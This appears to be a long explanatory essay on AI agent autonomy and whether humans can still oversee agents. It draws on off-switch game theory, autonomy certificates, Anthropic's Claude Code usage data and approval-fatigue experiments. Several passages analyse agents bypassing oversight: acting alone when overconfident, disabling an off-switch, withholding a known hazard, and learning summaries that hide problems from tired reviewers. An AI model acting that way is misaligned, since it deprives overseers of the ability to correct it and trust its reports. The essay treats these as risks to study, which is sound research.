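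Readers may also wonder about Amodei's motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft document for a possible public share sale. A frightening forecast can help promote a company's products by making them seem powerful. But Amodei is also asking for limits that would slow his own company, which people promoting a product don't usually do. A claim this large calls for independent evidence anyway, and his motives are another reason to look for it.

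Amodei (2026) accepts much of the warning but still wants to build very capable agents, so he doesn't reach the same conclusion as Mitchell and her colleagues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and on how societies govern them. He therefore proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The laws would also set speed limits, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pace development more generally.

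### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had little influence over their own economy, culture or government. By the definitions used here, this would be a passive loss of control.

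This argument rests mainly on competition. Suppose the firm with the coding agent has a rival. If both firms have engineers review every change, each earns £10 million a year. If only one stops reviewing, it earns £13 million by releasing faster, and the other earns £6 million. If both stop, each earns £8 million, because faults put customers off and neither releases faster than the other. Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by stopping. Both managers therefore stop, and each firm earns £2 million a year less than if both had kept reviewing.

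The numbers in the example are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring. They think companies that insist on strict human oversight could eventually become uncompetitive. However, their argument depends on companies gaining from delegation, and Demirer and colleagues found a modest rise in software releases, which suggests that the gains so far have often been small. While people remain the bottleneck elsewhere in the business, the pressure to remove them from review is weaker than in the example.

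The rest of the argument concerns a society that no longer needs people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies have to serve people because people have money to spend, which they have largely because companies need their work. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them, and fear that a state living on AI profits would do the same.

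Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on governments to protect them from bad markets, or on their votes to protect them from bad governments, because influence runs both ways. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes for decades. A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people get money without work, but they depend on the government for it, and the government no longer depends on them. All of this could happen without a plot by AI systems, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked.

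This argument is based on reasoning from history and economics, not on measurements of something already happening. Workers' steady share of income suggests, if anything, that the process had not gone far when the paper was written. To detect it, the paper proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. It also admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

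### How people could stop deciding

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, try to make the process measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to model which coalitions of people and AI systems can settle a decision and how those coalitions change over time. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose their say in decisions.

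The simplest way for people to lose control is disenfranchisement, in which somebody automates a decision and leaves people out of it. People can also lose control when AI systems in effect join the group that decides. Suppose five managers decide questions by majority vote and then give votes to four AI systems. A majority is now five votes out of nine, so the four systems and one manager can outvote the other four managers.

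Boudreaux considers the third, agenda control, the most subtle. All five managers still vote and no AI system does, but an AI system narrows fifty possible suppliers to three. The managers choose freely among those three, but they will never find out if all five would have preferred a supplier that the system left out.

Boudreaux told RAND that one could catch such changes early by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model is likely to affect human decision-making, much as developers already assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack. No audit is finished yet, and Moon and Boudreaux note that there is no widely accepted measure of the erosion.

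The proposed signs need careful interpretation. If managers overrode 20% of recommendations last year and 2% this year, the managers may have stopped thinking critically about them, or the recommendations may have improved. An auditor can't tell which from the override rate alone, and would also need to know how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

### Taking decisions back

The obvious objection is that people can reverse a delegation. The firm switched off its approval step with one setting and can switch it back on. Across a society, too, people tend to object when they dislike what is happening to them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on this ground, arguing that Kulveit and his co-authors include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would restrain it.

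Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. A trend that looks smooth may therefore split between countries or reverse.

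These are fair criticisms of anyone who treats gradual disempowerment as inevitable. But they offer less reassurance that resistance would succeed, since he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect.

Recent attempts to slow down are equally hard to interpret. Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Amodei's first essay, which suggests that people do notice and try to coordinate. The article also quotes Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company and doubts that the developers will stop, given the pressure from competitors and China. This is one executive's opinion, but he describes the same trap that the two software firms face.

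The main reply to the objection is that switching approval back on doesn't restore people's ability to judge the changes. Suppose the firm's engineers haven't read the billing code for three years, and the agent has changed most of it. An engineer can refuse changes again, but she no longer knows which ones to refuse. Boudreaux told RAND that people might lack the skills to take back control even if they had the chance, and that removing AI from all the decisions it had become part of would be costly and complex. In the end state of his model, AI systems would also have to agree to give power back.

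Kulveit and colleagues think the skills could start to disappear before delegation is complete. If a firm expects agents to do a job in five years, it has little reason to train a junior engineer for it now, and students have little reason to learn it. There is also evidence that overseeing AI can weaken the overseer. Even Jedlička supplies part of the reply when he describes how societies get stuck with early choices. Routines, sunk costs and the need to coordinate can keep a technology in use even when nobody would choose it now.

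Taking work back from AI is easy for one firm that delegated recently and still employs people who know the work. It is much harder for a whole industry that delegated years ago, though evidence for the loss of skills that Boudreaux describes so far comes more from his model than from measurements across an economy. A firm can preserve its ability to take the work back by having engineers make some repairs by hand every month. But it then pays for hours that its rival saves, and so faces the same competitive pressure that led it to delegate in the first place.

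## The case that autonomy must be judged by the evidence behind it

On the third view, an agent's autonomy can be judged only by comparing it with what people know about the agent. The progress view and the warning view, by contrast, treat growing autonomy as a good or bad sign in itself. Suppose two software firms let the same coding agent release repairs without approval. The first has records of 5,000 earlier repairs, knows how many failed and can undo a release within minutes. The second installed the agent yesterday. Only the first firm has good grounds for giving the agent this much autonomy.

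Judging autonomy by the evidence behind it can count against either of the other two views, so it isn't a compromise between them. A firm wastes its engineers' time if it still checks every change when it has strong evidence that its agent is reliable, but it takes a risk of unknown size if it stops checking because a demonstration went well.

### Five roles for the user

People need a way to describe an agent's freedom before they can compare it with the evidence. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision, separate from capability. Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user, and the firm's checkout repair can illustrate these roles.

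| Level | User's role | How the repair would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and makes the repair, and the agent helps when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can edit or take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the repair, and asks for her advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
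| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Mitchell and her colleagues rank agents by what the model decides, so an agent that writes its own code but must consult its user before every action ranks high on their scale and low on this one.

An agent's autonomy level doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and almost no power to do harm. They think level 5 may be justified where an agent works in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. A low level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved either, because they allow the "user" to be another AI agent.

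Autonomy is separable from capability, but this is more useful for restricting an agent's autonomy than for expanding it. A developer can always make a strong agent ask questions more often, but a weak agent that is stopped from asking them will work well alone only on simple tasks.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, should issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. For example,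 a certificate that covered the coding agent in the website repository would lapse once the firm gave the agent access to the billing repository.

To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user present, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass rate. If it falls short, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice in the one after, until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needed to pass.

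This test mixes up design decisions and capability, which Feng and colleagues want to separate. An agent may fail the first round because its developer built it to stop and wait for approval, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and in either case it could end up at level 4.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tries a cheaper method that scores an agent from the code connecting its model to tools and people, without running the agent. Three raters used it to score ten applications. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on which actions an agent could take.

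A buyer could also misread a certificate, which would show how often an agent consults her, but not whether its work is good or whether she would notice if it weren't. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a single click of approval first, and the two have different autonomy levels but similar risks. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest using an autonomy case to strengthen a safety case, the broader argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

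The public evidence is thin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents and recorded what their developers had published by the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the safety information that the index looks for, 44% was missing for chat assistants, which mostly work at levels 1 to 3. The share was 60% for browser agents, which work at levels 4 and 5, and 66% for business workflow agents, which often run at levels 3 to 5 once a company deploys them.

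So developers had published least about the kinds of agent with the most freedom, which is the opposite of what the third view requires. This pattern is only suggestive, because the index includes just five browser agents. Developers may also have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

### The Off-Switch Game

A certificate showing that an agent consulted people during tests would be worth more if people also had a reason to expect the agent to keep consulting them afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for such a reason in the agent's own incentives. They were responding to the well-known worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

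In their game, an agent whose only aim is to do what is best for a human is considering an action, but it isn't sure whether she would want it. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling her its plan and waiting. If it defers, she either lets the agent go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the agent believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the human knows the true value and chooses correctly, the agent's options have these expected values:

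- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring beats acting by 6 because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm, which avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The agent defers because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision, so it doesn't need an instinct for obedience.

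The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and shrinks further if the human makes mistakes. Let p be the agent's confidence that the action is good, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. Acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e. When acting is better than switching off, as in all the cases below, the agent should defer only if e is less than 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

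| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the agent should act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is 70% confident should defer even to a human who is wrong almost half the time, while one that is 99% confident should defer only to a human who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human who is never wrong, and it loses by deferring to anyone else.

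These calculations use the agent's confidence, justified or not. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 70%, but the agent puts it at 99%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates 9.7 for acting and about 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. At the true 70%, acting is worth 1 and deferring about 6.4. Even with good intentions, the agent bypasses a person who would probably have stopped a harmful action.

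An AI agent is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car should keep driving even if the toddler wants it to stop.

People don't usually make mistakes at a fixed rate, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

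σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the human permits the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the value that would be lost if her interruptions were random.

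*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions in this formula typically unrealistic and works out what the agent should do for any belief it holds and any pattern of human error. The pattern matters because people working under pressure may make their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra doubt strengthened an agent's incentive to defer, but too much made the agent less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything. The simulated agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the information it had, which suggests testing whether an agent that reports being 90% sure is right about 90% of the time.

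In this game, the human's decision is also the agent's only source of information about its goal. If the agent could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews this and other weaknesses, including the case of an agent that starts with a mistaken idea of the human's values or rationality. It also describes another way to get deference, by rewarding it directly in training. An agent trained this way might accept correction without calculating anything, but the theorem would then give no reason to trust it, so people would have to rely on evidence of how it behaves.

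### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and find that a well-meaning agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a woman wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent's code is equally likely to suit either version, and only the agent knows which. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

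If the agent always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall value is 1. They do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that a question means the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the overall value rises to 1.75.

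Garber and colleagues show that some obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information or the agent less, can make the agent defer to the human less often. But if the agent can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision herself.

So how often a real agent asks questions is, by itself, a poor basis for judging it. If the firm's coding agent asks half as many questions this month as last, it may have become overconfident, or it may have learnt which questions are worth an engineer's time. The firm would learn more by checking what information the agent had when it decided not to ask.

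### What the Oversight Game guarantees

The Off-Switch Game covers a single decision, while Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game covers a long series of them. In the Oversight Game, the agent either acts alone ("playing") or defers to the human ("asking"), and she can step in only if it asks.

The guarantee covers a change in what the agent does in any one situation, with everything the human does and everything the agent does in other situations held fixed. If the agent does at least as well by playing in that situation as by asking, then the human also does at least as well when the agent plays. The result needs two assumptions.

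One assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, its expected long-run value changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity, Φ. The two players' values are therefore

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent)

V(human) = Φ + U(human)

where U(agent) depends only on what the human does, and U(human) only on what the agent does. The other, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that U(human) doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

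The ask-burden assumption fails if the human benefits from being asked in a way that the agent's value doesn't reflect. For example, an engineer who answers the agent's questions about the billing code keeps up her knowledge of it. Suppose the agent stops asking, which raises Φ by 2 but lowers U(human) by 5 because she loses that knowledge. The agent is better off by 2, and she is worse off by 3 (2 − 5). The assumption rules out this loss of skill, which worries Kulveit and his co-authors.

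The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. But then the guarantee is almost trivial, because whatever is better for one is by definition better for the other. People who see autonomy as a warning sign doubt precisely that real agents share our goals.

Overman and Bayati also calculate how much of the guarantee remains if the goals match only roughly. If each player's reward at each step differs from a common reward by at most κ, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ, which is less than 1, is the weight each player gives the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99 and κ at only 0.1, the limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for one safety violation in their simplest experiment. The real loss might be much smaller, but even a small mismatch makes the guarantee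 weak over a long task.

The game also assumes that both players have full information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) tries to fill this gap. Tong imagines a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from the top shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The human operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of damage at 30%. She would approve the action because its expected value, by her estimate, is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

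In Tong's example, a robot incurs a penalty of 100 if it asks a human for permission. It expects her to say yes anyway, so it goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the action is dangerous. She would stop it if she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard. A coding agent that has read far more of a codebase than its supervisor could fail in the same way. Unlike Tong's robot, which can only act or ask, a real robot could also refuse to go ahead.

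Overman and Bayati tested their approach on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. They trained two language models, one as the agent and one as a simulated human, on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. At risky steps, the agent checked with the simulated human 99.4% of the time, and the simulated human exercised oversight 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%.

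This division of labour is impressive, but the scenarios specified in advance which steps were risky, how likely harm was and how severe it would be. The result shows that agents can learn when to ask if training rewards it and somebody has already identified the dangers. It doesn't show that real people would respond as reliably as the second model did.

### What an approval is worth

In practice, the firm has to decide whether an engineer should approve each of the agent's actions. The Off-Switch Game treats her attention as free, but the firm pays for it.

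Suppose each approval costs $0.50 of a reviewer's time, the agent makes one error per 2,000 actions on average, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Reviewing 2,000 actions then costs $1,000 and catches half an error on average, so the approvals are worth their cost only if an error costs more than $2,000. In general, if an approval costs c, an error occurs with probability p, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of errors, the break-even cost of an error is c/(pd).

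If a typical error is a wrong total that the firm can correct for $200, approving 2,000 actions costs $1,000 and saves $100, so the firm should let the agent work alone. If a typical error instead costs $50,000, the same approvals save $25,000, so the firm should keep them.

The break-even point can move for very different reasons. It rises to $20,000 if the agent improves until it makes only one error in 20,000 actions, but also if the agent stays the same and the engineer gets bored and catches only 5% of its errors. Approvals become less worthwhile in both cases. A manager who looks only at how rarely they catch anything will want to drop them, whether the firm has become safer, as in the first case, or less safe, as in the second.

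Better evidence can also make oversight much cheaper. Suppose the firm learns that 20 of every 2,000 actions are releases or payments, and that 90% of errors occur among those 20. Approving only those actions costs $10 and catches 0.45 of an error on average. Approval is then worth its cost whenever an error costs more than about $22, instead of $2,000. The agent can take the other 1,980 actions without approval, and the firm loses little protection. This works only if the firm or the agent can tell which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list how to do that as an open question for level 4 agents.

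### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement between the progress and warning views comes from people picturing different errors. People who see progress tend to think of faults that a programmer can undo in an afternoon, where the benefits of autonomy usually outweigh the risks, while people who see a warning think of harm that nobody can undo. Both may be right about different actions by the same agent.

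When harm is irreversible, whether an approval is worthwhile depends on a probability that nobody has measured well. Suppose the agent could permanently destroy the firm's customer records, at a cost of $10 million, and that the engineer would again catch half of such errors. A $0.50 approval is worthwhile if the chance of that error is more than one in ten million per action. An expert who puts the chance at one in a million would value each approval at $5, while one who puts it at one in a hundred million would value it at five cents. The coding agent makes 300 changes a day, so it would take about 90 years to make ten million, and we can't tell from its record so far which expert is right.

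The third view therefore needs a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. In practice, waiting for evidence means holding back autonomy in the meantime, while treating the absence of evidence of harm as sufficient means going ahead with it.

A reasonable rule is to grant freedom where people can undo an error and withhold it where they can't, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to extend it. Supporters of autonomy may fairly object that a sceptic can always demand one more test. The best protection against this is for the developer and the outside body to agree before testing on which results would be enough. Feng and colleagues' certificates would work roughly this way, since the outside body tests the agent against objectives already set out in the autonomy case.

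The firm may also be able to get around the unmeasured probability by making the error less expensive. If it keeps daily backups where the agent can't reach them, losing the records might cost $5,000 to fix instead of $10 million. Approvals would then be worth their cost only if the error happens more than once in 5,000 actions, and the firm can find that out from the agent's history within a few months. Backups wouldn't help if the agent published the records, because restoring them wouldn't undo the disclosure.

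## Whether people can still oversee more autonomous systems

An approval is worth little if the reviewer misses most errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught half of the coding agent's errors was worth her cost if a typical error cost more than $2,000. If she caught only one in ten, a typical error would have to cost more than $10,000 to justify her cost.

People disagree about what happens to that catch rate as agents do more on their own. Some think oversight changes form: people stop approving every step and instead watch the work, intervening when it goes wrong. Others think oversight decays because people keep approving and watching but notice less and less. The best-known evidence for a change of form comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code.

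### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and see when people interrupted. Its public API, through which other firms use its models, covered a much wider range of customers, but there the company could examine only single tool calls, such as one command or one web search. It sampled 998,481 of these calls.

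Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat as many new users arrived. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it as well as better models.

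Experienced users also supervised differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, without approving any action by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting. It concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action if they are able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

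Anthropic infers from its own staff's use of Claude Code that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is limited evidence, however, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company aren't typical users.

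On the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible, so a firm that required approval only for those would need very few approvals. But that is about 8,000 actions in the sample, and several reversible steps can together cause irreversible harm, which an analysis of single calls would miss.

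These figures also cover only one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and the Claude Code data overwhelmingly concern software, which is unusually easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works. Claude made the classifications and couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds.

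### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also stops to consult its user, which Anthropic counts as a kind of oversight. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these requests increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

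Stopping to ask a human resembles deferring in the Off-Switch Game and has the same weakness, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### What an interruption shows

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may mean that experienced users are more vigilant, or that their agents run into more problems. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

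If interruptions rise from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users, oversight could be getting better or worse. Suppose people interrupt only when the agent goes wrong. If it goes wrong in 10% of turns for both groups, new users catch 50% of the bad turns and experienced users catch 90%. But if experienced users give it harder tasks, it might go wrong in 18% of their turns and 6% of new users' turns. New users would then catch 83% of the bad turns and experienced users only 50%.

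Real interruptions are even harder to interpret because many are unrelated to danger. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help.

Turns also differ in length. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent when the user was a novice at the task, and about 12 when the user was an expert. Expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if the same gap separated new users from experienced ones, new users' 5% interruption rate would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9% rate would mean one per 133. Experienced users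 would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action.

Neither study measures the share of harmful actions that overseers catch in time. To calculate it, researchers need to know how many harmful actions nobody noticed, which usage records rarely reveal, and when people noticed the others. Timing matters because an engineer who interrupts an agent can prevent its next email but can't recall the one it just sent. People may also notice a harmful action much later, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

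### The irony of automation

The argument that oversight decays is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but also takes away the practice that prepared them to do so. As the machine becomes able to do more, the person becomes less ready to take over.

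*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, arguing that using them weakens the abilities people need to oversee them: "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the earlier paper against fully autonomous agents.

Oversight can weaken within an afternoon. Consider an engineer who has to repair a checkout page while judging whether each of a coding agent's commands is safe. After dozens of harmless requests, she may stop reading them (approval fatigue). She may also accept a bad suggestion because the agent is usually right (automation bias). And because the agent works faster than she can read, she may lose track of what it is doing and why (loss of situation awareness). If it then asks to change a tax table, she can read the request but doesn't know enough to judge it.

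Other losses build up over months, including the loss of skill that Kulveit and Boudreaux also describe. Mitchell and colleagues cite a range of studies on declining skill and critical thinking among people who use automated systems. One, on people writing essays with AI, found reduced connectivity between brain regions. This finding is far from showing that engineers become worse at reviewing an agent's code.

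Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose the agent can write a summary of its work that mentions the tax change or a smoother one that leaves it out. An alert engineer prefers the fuller summary, but a tired one approves the smoother summary more readily. If the developer then trains the model on approvals, the model learns to write summaries that make problems harder to notice. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

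### What developers say they do

Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), for which Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers described setting limits before an agent starts, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent acts, so counting approvals and interruptions misses some of the oversight people provide. This supports the view that oversight changes form.

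But some of the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do or assuming that code was correct once it passed its tests. Interviews can show that people take such shortcuts, but not how often they miss an error as a result. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.

In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched agents less closely as they gained confidence in them. They also said they adjusted their attention based on the risk, the complexity of the task and the time available. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it works only if people can tell which tasks are risky and whether the agent deserves their confidence.

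### Faults that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can tell whether a coding agent's work is correct. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with an agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, while another third had a fault that made the visible checks fail, and the rest had a silent fault that the checks missed. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

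Participants readily identified the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they left one unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a firm can't judge its oversight by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Time spent may be a better sign of careful review than confidence is, but participants must have spent some of the extra time fixing the fault after they found it.

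Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts for when to step in. This experiment doesn't support that, but it is too small to rule it out. Skill at Python did matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument. If people oversee agents better when they know the work well, they will oversee them less well as they lose that knowledge.

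### Dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the missing catch rate. In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people.

The 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and performed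 as well late in a session as early.

This is strong evidence of approval fatigue. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would be worth paying only if an error cost more than about $7,350. If she caught only 5%, that threshold would rise to $20,000.

The results also show that people would add little to the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed. At their usual rate they would have caught about 16, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Given that gain, having a person approve every action as well would save money only if an error cost more than about $175,000.

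Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a specially built environment with none of their own data at risk, and might have checked commands more carefully if their own work could have been deleted. On the other hand, every session contained a dangerous command. Such commands are presumably much rarer in real work, which probably makes it harder to stay alert. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would block.

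Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. About 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

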